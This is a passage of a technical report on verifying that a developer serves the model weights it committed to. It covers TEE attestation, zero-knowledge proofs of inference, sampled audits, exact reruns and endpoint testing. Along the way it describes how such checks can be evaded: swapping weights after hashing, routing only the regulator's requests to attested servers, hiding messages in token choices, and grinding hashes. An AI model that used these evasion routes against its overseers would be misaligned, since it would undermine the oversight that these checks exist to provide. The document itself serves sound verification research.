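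Attesting which weights are loaded relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Phones use TEEs to protect face-unlock data. On servers, Intel and AMD processors can isolate a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and encrypt its memory. NVIDIA has extended this protection to GPUs, the chips that run large models. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, NVIDIA's H100 GPU has offered this mode to all customers since June 2024. Cloud companies sell the combination of protected processors and GPUs as confidential computing.

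### One attested answer from start to finish

Suppose the developer in the March example wants to show that its servers still run the weights the auditor tested. One server would go through these steps:

1. The server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the software as it loads and keeps the result, called a measurement, where the software cannot change it.
2. The software sends each GPU a random number and receives a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings.
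3. A loading program copies the weights into protected memory and computes their root.
4. The program generates a pair of signing keys. The private key never leaves protected memory.
5. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The program passes the nonce, the root and its public key to the processor, which signs them together with the measurement.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the measurement with a list of approved programs, and compares the root with the March commitment.
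7. From then on, the program signs every prompt and answer with its private key, and the user's software checks the signature.

The report in step 5 is

*report* = Sign( *measurement*, H(*root* ‖ *public key* ‖ *nonce*) ).

Without the nonce, the developer could save a good report in March and send it again in September. If the developer restarts the machine with other software, the signing key disappears from memory, and the new software needs a new key and a new report. A valid signature therefore links an answer to the software and weights in the original report.

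The verifier trusts the report because its signature can be traced to the chip maker. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. On an Intel server, a separate protected program signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. An NVIDIA GPU creates an attestation key each time it starts and signs it with an identity key built into the chip. The verifier checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The GPU's report shows that the chip is genuine and in its protected mode, while the hash of the weights comes from the loading program.

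If the user who received dangerous help in September had kept the signed answer, the auditor could tell whether the March weights produced it. The signature would also protect the developer against a user who made up the conversation.

### Hashing the weights once

Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights for every answer would be impractical. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system that hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses the result. They designed it to let several parties put confidential data into one model without trusting the server or each other, but its records also identify the model.

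They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on a server with one H100. Hashing took between 58 and 65 seconds. For each answer, the system then signs

*record* = Sign( H(π, σ_in, σ_M, *output*), *nonce* ),

where π is the system prompt, σ_in is a signed hash of the user's input and σ_M is the signed hash of the weights, including any adapter. In one of their applications, asking the processor to sign each record added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Signing with a key that the processor had vouched for once, as in the steps above, added 0.003% to 0.005%.

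An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. At the same speed, an 810 GB model would take about 50 minutes to hash, or about 11 minutes at the rate Meiklejohn and colleagues reached by hashing parts of a file in parallel. Either delay is tolerable for a server that runs for weeks, but awkward for a developer that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

The program has to hash the copy of the weights in protected memory that it will use. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again, somecould swap the file in between. The program can also handle reduced-precision copies by loading the committed weights, checking their root, and converting them inside protected memory. The attestation report then links the converted weights to the commitment without a separate record of how the developer made them.

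### Why someone has to read the loading code

The processor measures the software, but it signs whatever root of the weights the software gives it. A dishonest loading program could hash the March file, load a different one and still obtain a genuine report. A person could detect this from the measurement only if someone had read the program's code and knew that the measurement corresponded to it.

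*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how auditors can check which program a provider is running when the provider publishes its source code. They compare the fingerprint of the program built from that code with the one in the hardware's certificate. This works only if building the same source code twice gives exactly the same program, which takes some care to arrange. Public logs keep old certificates and code changes, so an auditor can find out later what ran on a particular day.

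A frontier developer that refuses to publish the code that serves its models could let an auditor read the code in private and publish only its measurement, with the auditor's signature. Alternatively, it could publish a small loading program and keep the rest of the code secret. But the secret code would still run on the same machine after the weights are hashed, so the loading program would have to keep sole control of the signing key and prevent the secret code from fetching other weights.

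The review must also cover what people can do to the machine after it starts. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing server software, can normally open a command line inside a running protected virtual machine. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore measures the AI program as well as the virtual machine, and gives decryption keys only to an approved program. EnclaveX is meant to stop a cloud company's staff from reading customers' data. When the developer is being examined, its own staff are the administrators, and they could use a command line to replace the weights after the verifier has received the report. The approved software should therefore have no remote login.

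Every software update changes the measurement. A developer that updates its serving code weekly needs an auditor who can review the changes just as often, or who approves urgent fixes immediately and reviews them afterwards.

### What it costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than half. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports the slowdown for two models under heavy use, and Schambach and colleagues measured a small model on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs with and without protection on a single machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips.

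| Hardware | Model | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama, 8 billion weights | Under 7% | *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* |
| H100 | Llama, 70 billion | Near zero | *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 11.5–20.2% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |
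| One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Typically about 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculates as fast with protection as without it. Delays arise when data and instructions pass between chips, because the hardware encrypts them on the way. Protection added about 12 microseconds each time the processor sent work to a GPU. With standard software, a model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 such handovers for every step of text generation. This lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and cut output by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

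Software can avoid most of these delays by bundling the instructions for a whole step and not making the GPU wait while each finished token travels back to the processor. These delays probably explain the high figures for small models on a single GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found that losses of 4% to 8% on H100s shrank as the GPUs handled more text at once.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because encryption takes about a tenth of the bandwidth. This matters most while a model processes the prompt, so the performance loss is larger when answers are short. In the tests on eight B200s, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Training depends more on this traffic, and its loss was 10% to 13%. A developer that also wanted attested training would have to accept that loss.

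For a developer that serves users with 100,000 GPUs, a 3% loss is equivalent to losing 3,000 GPUs. That is expensive, but zero-knowledge proofs would require far more computation. However, the most favourable figures come from interested parties. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which reports up to 98% of normal performance, promotes NVIDIA's own chips.

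NVIDIA's current server designs protect up to eight GPUs together. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for an 810 GB model and its users' conversations. Larger models, and services that read prompts on one machine and write answers on another, need fast links between machines. In protected mode, a GPU cannot send data directly to a GPU in another machine, so the data takes a slower route through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this slower route, but they expect future hardware to make it unnecessary.

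### Private prompts and proven models

Companies have built attested services mainly to keep customers' data private, which requires less than proving which model answered. A customer who worries about privacy needs to know that the software does not store or forward prompts, but may not care which weights it loads. A service can give that assurance without giving a verifier the hash of the weights. It can also provide the hash without showing that prompts stay private, which may be enough for the verifier.

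Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software for its servers and records measurements of it in a public log. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Researchers can therefore examine the software that will handle the data. The system is designed to keep Apple from reading requests, not to let a regulator check that the model matches one it has tested.

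OpenAI is testing a similar service for businesses, called Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that a small group of companies was trying it, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI has not said when others will get access. A companion service checks requests for signs of abuse without leaving customers' data with OpenAI, since a provider that cannot read prompts would otherwise have trouble noticing misuse.

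Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) counts among the systems that keep inputs and weights secret. No public service is known to use the design. In October 2026, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic would bring in technology and staff from Opaque, a confidential-computing company, to make AI agents' work more secure.

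Smaller companies have gone further. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere introduced encrypted processing in its Model Vault service in September 2026 and said it would publish all the serving software so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. 0G (2026) runs open models on other people's servers and signs every answer with a key created inside the TEE. Its announcement describes the signature as proof that the answer came from genuine protected hardware and that nobody tampered with it. The three protections it lists do not include a hash of the weights, so the signature alone may identify the machine but not the model.

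Confer, an AI assistant from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, comes closer to what a verifier would want. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, the whole service, including its language models, runs on open-source software that users can verify. A developer of closed models would also need an auditor to confirm what the hash of its weights represents.

These services have come under suspicion despite attestation. Miller describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many AI providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which processes all its customers' requests in TEEs.

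*Beyond Training* (2026) assesses how ready such tools are for regulators. It notes that Google and Amazon rent out suitable machines but do not offer attested answers through their main AI model services. It still concludes that companies could comply with a legal requirement in two to three years, which seems plausible for models that fit on one machine. Ristea and Mavroudis are more cautious because a large commercial service would also need a system for managing all the keys, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

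### Running the audit inside the hardware

An auditor can also use a TEE for the safety test itself. Schnabl and colleagues proposed this in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The developer does not have to show the auditor its weights, and the auditor does not have to show the developer its questions. An audit of this kind could run as follows:

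1. Both sides read the test program and agree on it.
2. The program starts in a TEE, and both sides check its attestation.
3. The developer sends its encrypted weights. The program decrypts them and publishes their root.
4. The auditor sends its encrypted questions.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the scores.
6. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement of the program, the root of the weights, a hash of the questions and the scores.

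The third and fourth steps fix which model is tested before the auditor supplies the questions, as commit-sample-prove requires. The developer reads the program to check that it cannot send the weights out, and the auditor checks that it counts the answers fairly. Compared with the trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, this procedure adds a signed report that outsiders can check.

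The audit report is more useful if the developer's servers attest too. A user who receives a signed answer can then look up the root of the weights and find the audit of the same root. The auditor does not need to stay involved, and the developer cannot attach the old scores to a new model. *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes such methods as an efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs.

A fixed list of questions suits this arrangement best. Testers who search for failures by trial and error must read the model's answers to write new prompts, so the program has to release much more than a score. The developer may object that testers could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Limiting the number of answers would reduce that risk but make the search less thorough.

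The same approach would help a custodian that holds encrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a service that releases a model's key only after verifying that a machine runs the expected software. The keyholders in an escrow scheme could likewise give their shares only to an approved test program, so nobody would have to trust the operator of the machine that combines the shares.

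### Chip makers, other machines and hidden prompts

A verifier who accepts an attestation trusts the company that made the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design prevents a chip maker from working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for an unprotected machine. Checking the GPU as well as the CPU would not help much, because the program that hashes the weights runs on the CPU. A rival of the United States may not be willing to trust Intel or AMD, even if a national regulator is.

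Researchers have also found faults in the chips, including one that could let attackers forge attestations using software alone, so verifiers need to reject reports from machines with outdated firmware. People with physical access to a machine have defeated TEEs, and a developer usually has that access. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for international agreements should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, instead of impossible. Under that approach, inspectors could make up for some of the chips' weaknesses by visiting the machines and checking their seals.

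Each report covers a single machine, so a developer with 1,000 servers could attest only 50. Signed answers help if customers' software rejects every answer without a valid signature, because the developer must then serve those customers from attested machines. But if only the regulator checks signatures, the developer could send the regulator's requests to the 50 attested servers and everyone else's to the rest. The developer's own staff and AI agents may also use models without asking for signatures, and finding those models requires monitoring whole data centres.

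A report on the weights alone also omits much of what affects an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis propose that the provider commit to the serving configuration as well, so that any change to it produces a different report. Duddu and He's records include the system prompt. If the prompt is secret, its owner can publish a commitment to it, and a verifier can check that the prompt has stayed the same without reading it. Duddu and He's system also uses a second model to check each answer for confidential information and a third to rewrite the answer if necessary. Each of these two models produces its own signed record, which shows whether the user received the main model's words or a revised version.

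Commercial services often place such filters on separate machines. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, takes over requests that Claude Fable 5's classifier flags. If both models ran on attested servers, users would receive a valid signature from either one, but with a different root for each model. The developer would have to publish both roots and attest the classifier too, or a verifier could not tell whether the classifier had sent a request to the right model. Web searches are harder to cover because a signed record can fix the text the model received, but repeating the search may not return the same text.

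## Checking outputs against the committed weights

A verifier who relies on attestation has to trust the company that made the server's chips. Checking the answers themselves can avoid this. Once a developer has committed to a set of weights, it can prove mathematically that a given answer came from them. The proof can keep the weights secret, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. Alternatively, a checker can run the same question through the model again and compare the results. This takes about as much computation as the original answer, but the checker needs a copy of the weights, and two honest runs of the same model can produce different text.

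### What a proof of inference states

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer shows that it knows weights *W* for which

root(*W*) = *R* and *P*(*W*, *x*, *s*) = *y*.

Here *R* is the root the developer published, *P* is the program that runs the model, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *s* is a random seed. The statement must include the seed because services usually pick each token at random, according to probabilities the model computes. Without a fixed seed, the developer could pick tokens freely and attribute them to chance. The verifier learns that the committed weights produced the answer, but nothing else about them.

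As with proofs of training, the developer has to turn the whole calculation into equations. A model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion additions and multiplications per token, and each one requires computationally heavy cryptographic work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. In its tests on Meta's Llama-2-7B, the leading proof system zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce one proof on a consumer graphics card, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds.

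Systems such as zkLLM, like the earlier proofs of training, handle only whole-number arithmetic. A developer could make the proofs exact by serving everyone a whole-number version of its model, but *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such arithmetic is inefficient on modern GPUs.

In 2026, one experimenter reported proving the chip's exact arithmetic instead. Proving that a token came from a committed model took over a million times as long as the original forward pass (one run through the model's layers). The models and inputs were tiny, and the proofs hid the weights but not the architecture. Proofs for a version that used whole-number arithmetic were about ten times faster. But that version's scores differed slightly from the real ones, so a dishonest developer could sometimes choose between two tokens without contradicting the proof. Those choices could carry a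 hidden message at about 0.3 bits per token.

### Whether sampling makes a millionfold cost bearable

The same experimenter argued that a millionfold computing overhead is practical because the verifier can ask for proofs after the fact, and only for a few random tokens. If a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it can prove one token in every billion. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites traffic of about two trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter. At that volume, the developer could prove 2,000 tokens a day. If 0.1% of all tokens came from other weights, the checks would have an 86% chance of including at least one of them in a day, and over 99% in three days.

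According to a reply based on conversations with specialists, long contexts make proofs much more expensive. Each new token depends on all the earlier tokens in the conversation, so the proof has to cover those too. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, the cost rises by another factor of about 10,000, and the same budget in the OpenRouter example would pay for one proof every five days. The specialists said that solutions were on the way.

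The experimenter answered that a model already saves intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The developer could publish hashes of these results, and each proof could then cover only the step from the saved results to the next token. This reduces the proving work again, but each false step could smuggle out both a token and its saved results, which the experimenter put at about 30 kB for one large model. The amount of data a developer could expect to hide before a check caught it rose from gigabytes to tens of terabytes. One false step might also steer the rest of an answer, since the later steps would start from false results and still pass.

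The reply also mentioned programming errors in earlier proof systems that let people prove false statements without anyone noticing. A verifier therefore has to trust both the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs.

### Random audits with a margin for rounding

IMMACULATE, which Guo and colleagues presented in February 2026, allows for small numerical differences and needs proofs only for a few answers. An audit has five steps:

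1. The developer commits to a full-precision reference version of its model.
2. Its servers answer users as usual, with a faster version at lower precision. For each token, they save the scores from which the software picked it (the logits), and they send a commitment to these scores along with the answer.
3. The auditor asks questions as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after it has the answer.
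4. The developer runs the reference model on the same question, makes it follow the tokens in the answer, and proves how far its scores are from the saved ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the scores are too far apart.

The reference model must follow the same tokens. Otherwise, a tiny difference could change a word early in the answer, and the two texts would have little in common after that.

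Guo and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities and measure the distance between the two sets, *p* and *q*, as ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|. The distance is 0 if the model assigns the same probabilities both times and 1 if the two sets don't overlap. The table gives the share of tokens with a distance above 0.1.

| Model | Normal 16-bit serving | 8-bit copy | Smaller model in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
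| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (mixture of experts) | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (mixture of experts) | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

Single answers are harder to judge than the averages, which are easy to tell apart. The auditor's rule caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit copy. The estimated rate of false alarms was below one in 100,000. That estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the extreme values, because the few thousand honest answers in the tests produced no false alarms.

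Audits can expose a developer that cheats often, even if each audit has a low detection rate. With 3,000 audits a day and an alarm only after four flagged answers, an honest developer would face at most a one-in-ten-million chance of a false alarm each day. If an audit catches only 1% of false answers, a developer that cheats on 10% of its answers would still have at least a 30% chance of being exposed each day, and would almost certainly be exposed within a month.

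Saving and committing to the scores slowed the servers by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. This is far below a factor of a million because the prototype runs the reference model in a trusted execution environment on an Intel CPU instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. The verifier doesn't have to trust the GPUs that serve customers, but still has to trust Intel.

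Guo and colleagues assume that the developer wants to save money, cheats on at least 10% of requests and would not pay extra to cheat. These assumptions fit a company that overcharges its customers better than one that hides a dangerous model from a regulator. A secretly fine-tuned copy costs as much to run as the original, and the experiments did not include one. The method is also weak at detecting rare cheating. If 0.1% of answers come from an 8-bit copy and an audit catches 1% of those, the auditor will flag one answer in 100,000, which is no more than the upper estimate of the false alarm rate.

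### Checking one path through the network

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues proposed a much cheaper protocol, in which the verifier checks one thin path through the calculation. In symbols, node *j* adds up the weighted values *a*ᵢ from the previous layer and applies a simple function φ:

*a*ⱼ = φ( Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ ).

The developer commits to its weights once. With each answer, it also sends a commitment to the values of all the nodes. The verifier picks a random node in the last layer. The developer opens that node's value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them, and the verifier repeats the sum to check the node's value. Next, the verifier picks at random one of the nodes that feed into it, checks that node the same way, and continues back through the layers to the prompt.

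Checking scattered nodes would work less well than checking a path. Similar models compute nearly the same values in their early layers, so a check there would probably pass even if the answer came from a model other than the committed one. A path always includes the late layers and ends at the prompt, which the developer can't change.

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether such paths can distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version, which has very similar weights. On 25 texts, the average difference between the two models grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. Two versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, also differed on all 176,100 paths tested, although they had learned to recognise dogs about equally well. The researchers then tried to forge node values for the chat model. Across about 3.5 million paths, the closest forgery differed from the true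 values by 0.373, where zero would be a perfect match.

Committing to the node values of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, about 67,000 times less than a zkLLM proof took on the same machine. The check took the verifier about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger than zkLLM's, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB.

This method takes little computation but has two serious weaknesses. First, the verifier sees real weights. In a layer with 4,096 nodes, 4,603 random paths would reveal the incoming weights of about two-thirds of the nodes, so a thorough audit would reveal much of the model. The developer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof for each path, which should still take much less computation than a proof for the whole network, but Anchuri and colleagues have not built this.

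The other weakness is that the guarantee covers only the case where a developer runs a different model. A developer that forges the values freely might change a single node in a layer of *N* nodes, and a random path has at most a 1/*N* chance of passing through that node. With 4,096 nodes, the verifier would need at least 18,900 paths for a 99% chance of finding the change. For language models, it is still an open problem whether the method can be secure against every kind of forgery.

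### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

A rerun requires no new cryptography. The verifier, or a custodian with a deposited copy, feeds the recorded prompt into the committed weights and compares the result with the recorded one. Rounding complicates the comparison, as it does with repeated training steps, because its effect depends on the order of additions. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

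GPUs keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. But when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

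Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to an exact rerun, all of which they consider fairly easy to remove:

| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software picks tokens at random | Record the random seeds, and avoid sources of randomness that nobody can replay |
| In some mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch affect which weights process a token | Rerun the whole batch |
| The order of additions changes the rounding | Use whole-number arithmetic, or hardware and software that always add in the same order |
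| Numbers exceed the range of their format | Let them wrap around instead of stopping at the maximum |
| Two systems round differently, for example after a division | Use the same rounding rules on both |
| A chip makes an error | Repeat a calculation when the results differ widely, and use error-correcting memory |

The fourth and least obvious obstacle is that the order of addition can change the result when sums stop at a format's maximum. In a format that holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, 127 + 50 would then give 127, and subtracting 50 would leave 77. Adding 50 and −50 first would leave 127. If numbers wrap around instead, 127 + 50 becomes −79, and subtracting 50 brings the total back to 127, so the order doesn't matter.

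### Recording the order instead of changing it

Whole-number arithmetic would require a developer to change how it serves its model. Cankaya found that it's usually enough to record how the servers did the calculation. With ordinary versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running models, repeated runs matched in every bit as long as five things stayed the same:

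- the type of GPU
- the weights, in the precision that the servers use
- the division of the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. Services that read prompts and write answers in the same batch must also record each request's stage and length. The content of other users' requests never affected the result.

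The exceptions came from software that lets parallel parts of a sum add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain programs for models with integer weights. One such model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave different results on repeated runs. Qwen3 8B did so under one setting but not another.

The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU that produced the output. Cankaya built a program for ordinary CPUs that reproduces every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. For one attention block, a main component of a language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers on a 4,000-token sequence. The program doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, but Cankaya expects the method would extend to both.

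Comparing text alone is a weak test, because two similar models often produce the same sentence. The developer should therefore also record a hash of some internal values from late in the calculation, such as the last layer's values for the final token. Even a lightly fine-tuned copy would almost certainly produce a different hash, but such a copy might pass under IMMACULATE's margin for rounding.

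Exact matching can also expose other false claims. For example, if a developer secretly added its own requests to a batch, the larger batch could change the rounding, in which case the hash would not match the record. With software that gives the same result for any batch size, a rerun is simpler but can't reveal the extra requests. Cankaya suggests that a verifier who cares about batch size could require software whose results depend on it.

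Exact reruns also let a verifier settle disputes with little computation. Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure for two servers that give different answers, at least one of them honest. Both servers commit to their intermediate results, and the verifier compares these halfway through the calculation, then halfway through the half where they first diverged, and so on. In a calculation of a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first disputed step, and the verifier repeats only that one. *EigenAI* (2026) presents a system in which independent parties settle disputes by rerunning the calculation, and warns that even one bit of random variation would make honest disagreement hard to distinguish from cheating.

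A custodian can run safety tests on a deposited model with a simplified program that gives equivalent answers. To reproduce outputs exactly, the custodian needs a program that also adds numbers in the same order as the developer's servers. The developer must therefore deposit either its real serving software or a precise description of how that software adds numbers.

### What repeatable serving costs

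A developer that prefers not to record batch sizes can make its service batch-invariant, so that an answer doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, popularised the approach with He (2025), *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Reported figures for the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and 34.35% for LMSYS's own. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines' method, and a participant in a 2026 online discussion cited 5% for the company's own training runs. These figures probably come from different tasks and stages of development.

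The slowdown can be much worse when only some customers want repeatable answers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for a repeatable answer forced its whole batch onto slower software, and throughput fell by 56%.

More recent systems have lower overhead. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its V4 model and software to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal overall and negligible for generating text. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported that their system, Detent, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, while the built-in repeatable modes of two common serving programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They measured this on Llama 3.1 70B and a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, each on four H100 GPUs.

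Detent is fast because many of the quickest GPU routines already give the same result for any batch. Results vary when the serving software switches between routines as the batch changes, so Detent fixes the choice of routines before serving begins. The developer could add these settings to its signed manifest. But settings tuned for one kind of traffic can be up to 4.17 times slower on another, so a developer whose traffic changes would have to commit to new settings from time to time.

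Given these results, cost is no longer a strong argument against exact reruns, at least for models that run on a few GPUs. There is less evidence for the largest commercial services, and most of it comes from DeepSeek.

### Who picks the answers to check

Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day and 0.1% of them come from uncommitted weights. A verifier who reruns 4,603 random answers has a 99% chance of finding at least one that came from uncommitted weights, by the same formula as for blocks of a file. If each answer involves 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, the reruns take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly an hour and a half on one H100 at full speed. Real reruns would be slower, but would still take a trivial amount of computation compared with running the service.

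The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false answer. An exact rerun almost always does. If a check catches only one false answer in a hundred, the verifier needs about 100 times as many checks.

Random sampling is also unlikely to catch rare, targeted cheating. If the developer diverts just 100 of its 100 million daily answers to another model, the verifier would need about 4.6 million checks to detect this reliably. When the concern is a particular subject, such as biology, the verifier can take more of its sample from answers on that subject, as long as the developer labels answers by subject before it knows which ones will be checked.

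The order of events matters as much as the size of the sample:

1. The developer records each prompt and answer, with the seed and the hash of the internal numbers, and puts the records in a Merkle tree.
2. At the end of the day, it publishes the root and the number of answers.
3. The verifier then picks random positions in the tree.
4. The developer opens those records, and the reruns or proofs begin.

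If the verifier picked the positions beforehand, the developer could use the committed weights for the answers at those positions and other weights for the rest. The developer shouldn't make the selection either, even by a rule that seems random. Baker and colleagues consider a rule under which the developer keeps only records whose hashes fall in a certain range. A dishonest developer could make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell inside or outside that range, as needed.

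Baker and colleagues estimate that storing all the records would cost about 0.01% as much as producing the answers. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the records contain users' conversations and some customers choose services that keep no data. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after a few days or letting large customers keep their own. An auditor can avoid the privacy problem by posing as a customer and checking only its own conversations, as in IMMACULATE. But it then learns only about answers to questions like its own, and the check works only if the developer can't recognise the auditor.

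A dishonest developer could also leave answers out of the tree. If every user receives a receipt, their software can check that the tree contains their answers and report any that are missing. Internal use leaves no such receipts, so a verifier would have to capture traffic inside the data centres.

### Choosing between a proof and a rerun

The methods differ most in who sees the weights and whom the verifier has to trust.

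| Method | Extra cost of serving | Cost of one check | Who sees the weights | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Record-keeping | 388 seconds with zkLLM for a 7-billion-weight model | Only the developer | The cryptography and the proof software |
| IMMACULATE prototype | 0.3–1% | 400–900 times the original answer | Only the developer | Intel, and the estimated rate of false alarms |
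| Random paths | 5.8 milliseconds per answer in tests | About 12 milliseconds | The verifier sees part of them | That nobody can forge convincing node values |
| Exact rerun | Record-keeping, or 4–17% more time per token with Detent | About the same as the original answer | Whoever runs the check | The machine that does the rerun |

Exact reruns are currently the best choice for a national regulator with a trusted custodian. They take little compute and detect small changes to the weights that other low-compute methods might miss. The custodian would have to protect users' prompts as carefully as the weights.

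Two rival states would find reruns harder to arrange, because neither wants to give its weights to the other. They could do the reruns on an isolated machine with a very slow connection to the outside, which would protect the weights much better than it would protect ideas. If leaks were limited to one kilobit per second, copying a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but a ten-kilobyte description of a secret training method would take only 80 seconds.

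Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that risk and are already practical for small models. At zkLLM's measured speed, 4,603 proofs for Llama-2-7B would take one consumer graphics card about three weeks. Frontier models have far more weights and handle much longer conversations, so states that wanted proofs for these models would have to accept much smaller samples or wait for more efficient methods.

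## Testing a served model through its public interface

Attestation, proofs and exact reruns all need the developer's help. Without it, an outsider can still buy access to a model, send it questions and study the answers. One answer reveals little, but hundreds of answers show measurable patterns, which usually change when the weights are replaced. An auditor can test an endpoint (the address where a company serves a model under a given name) by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model or with the endpoint's earlier answers.

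### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

Openly published weights are the easiest case, because the auditor can download them and run its own copy. In 2024 many companies rented out access to Meta's open Llama models, and their customers could not tell whether they were getting the published weights or a cheaper version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for this situation:

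1. The auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. It collects about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint (E) and ten from its reference copy (R), with the same settings.
3. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. The average count is *s*.
4. It computes *D* = *s*(R,R) + *s*(E,E) − 2*s*(R,E).

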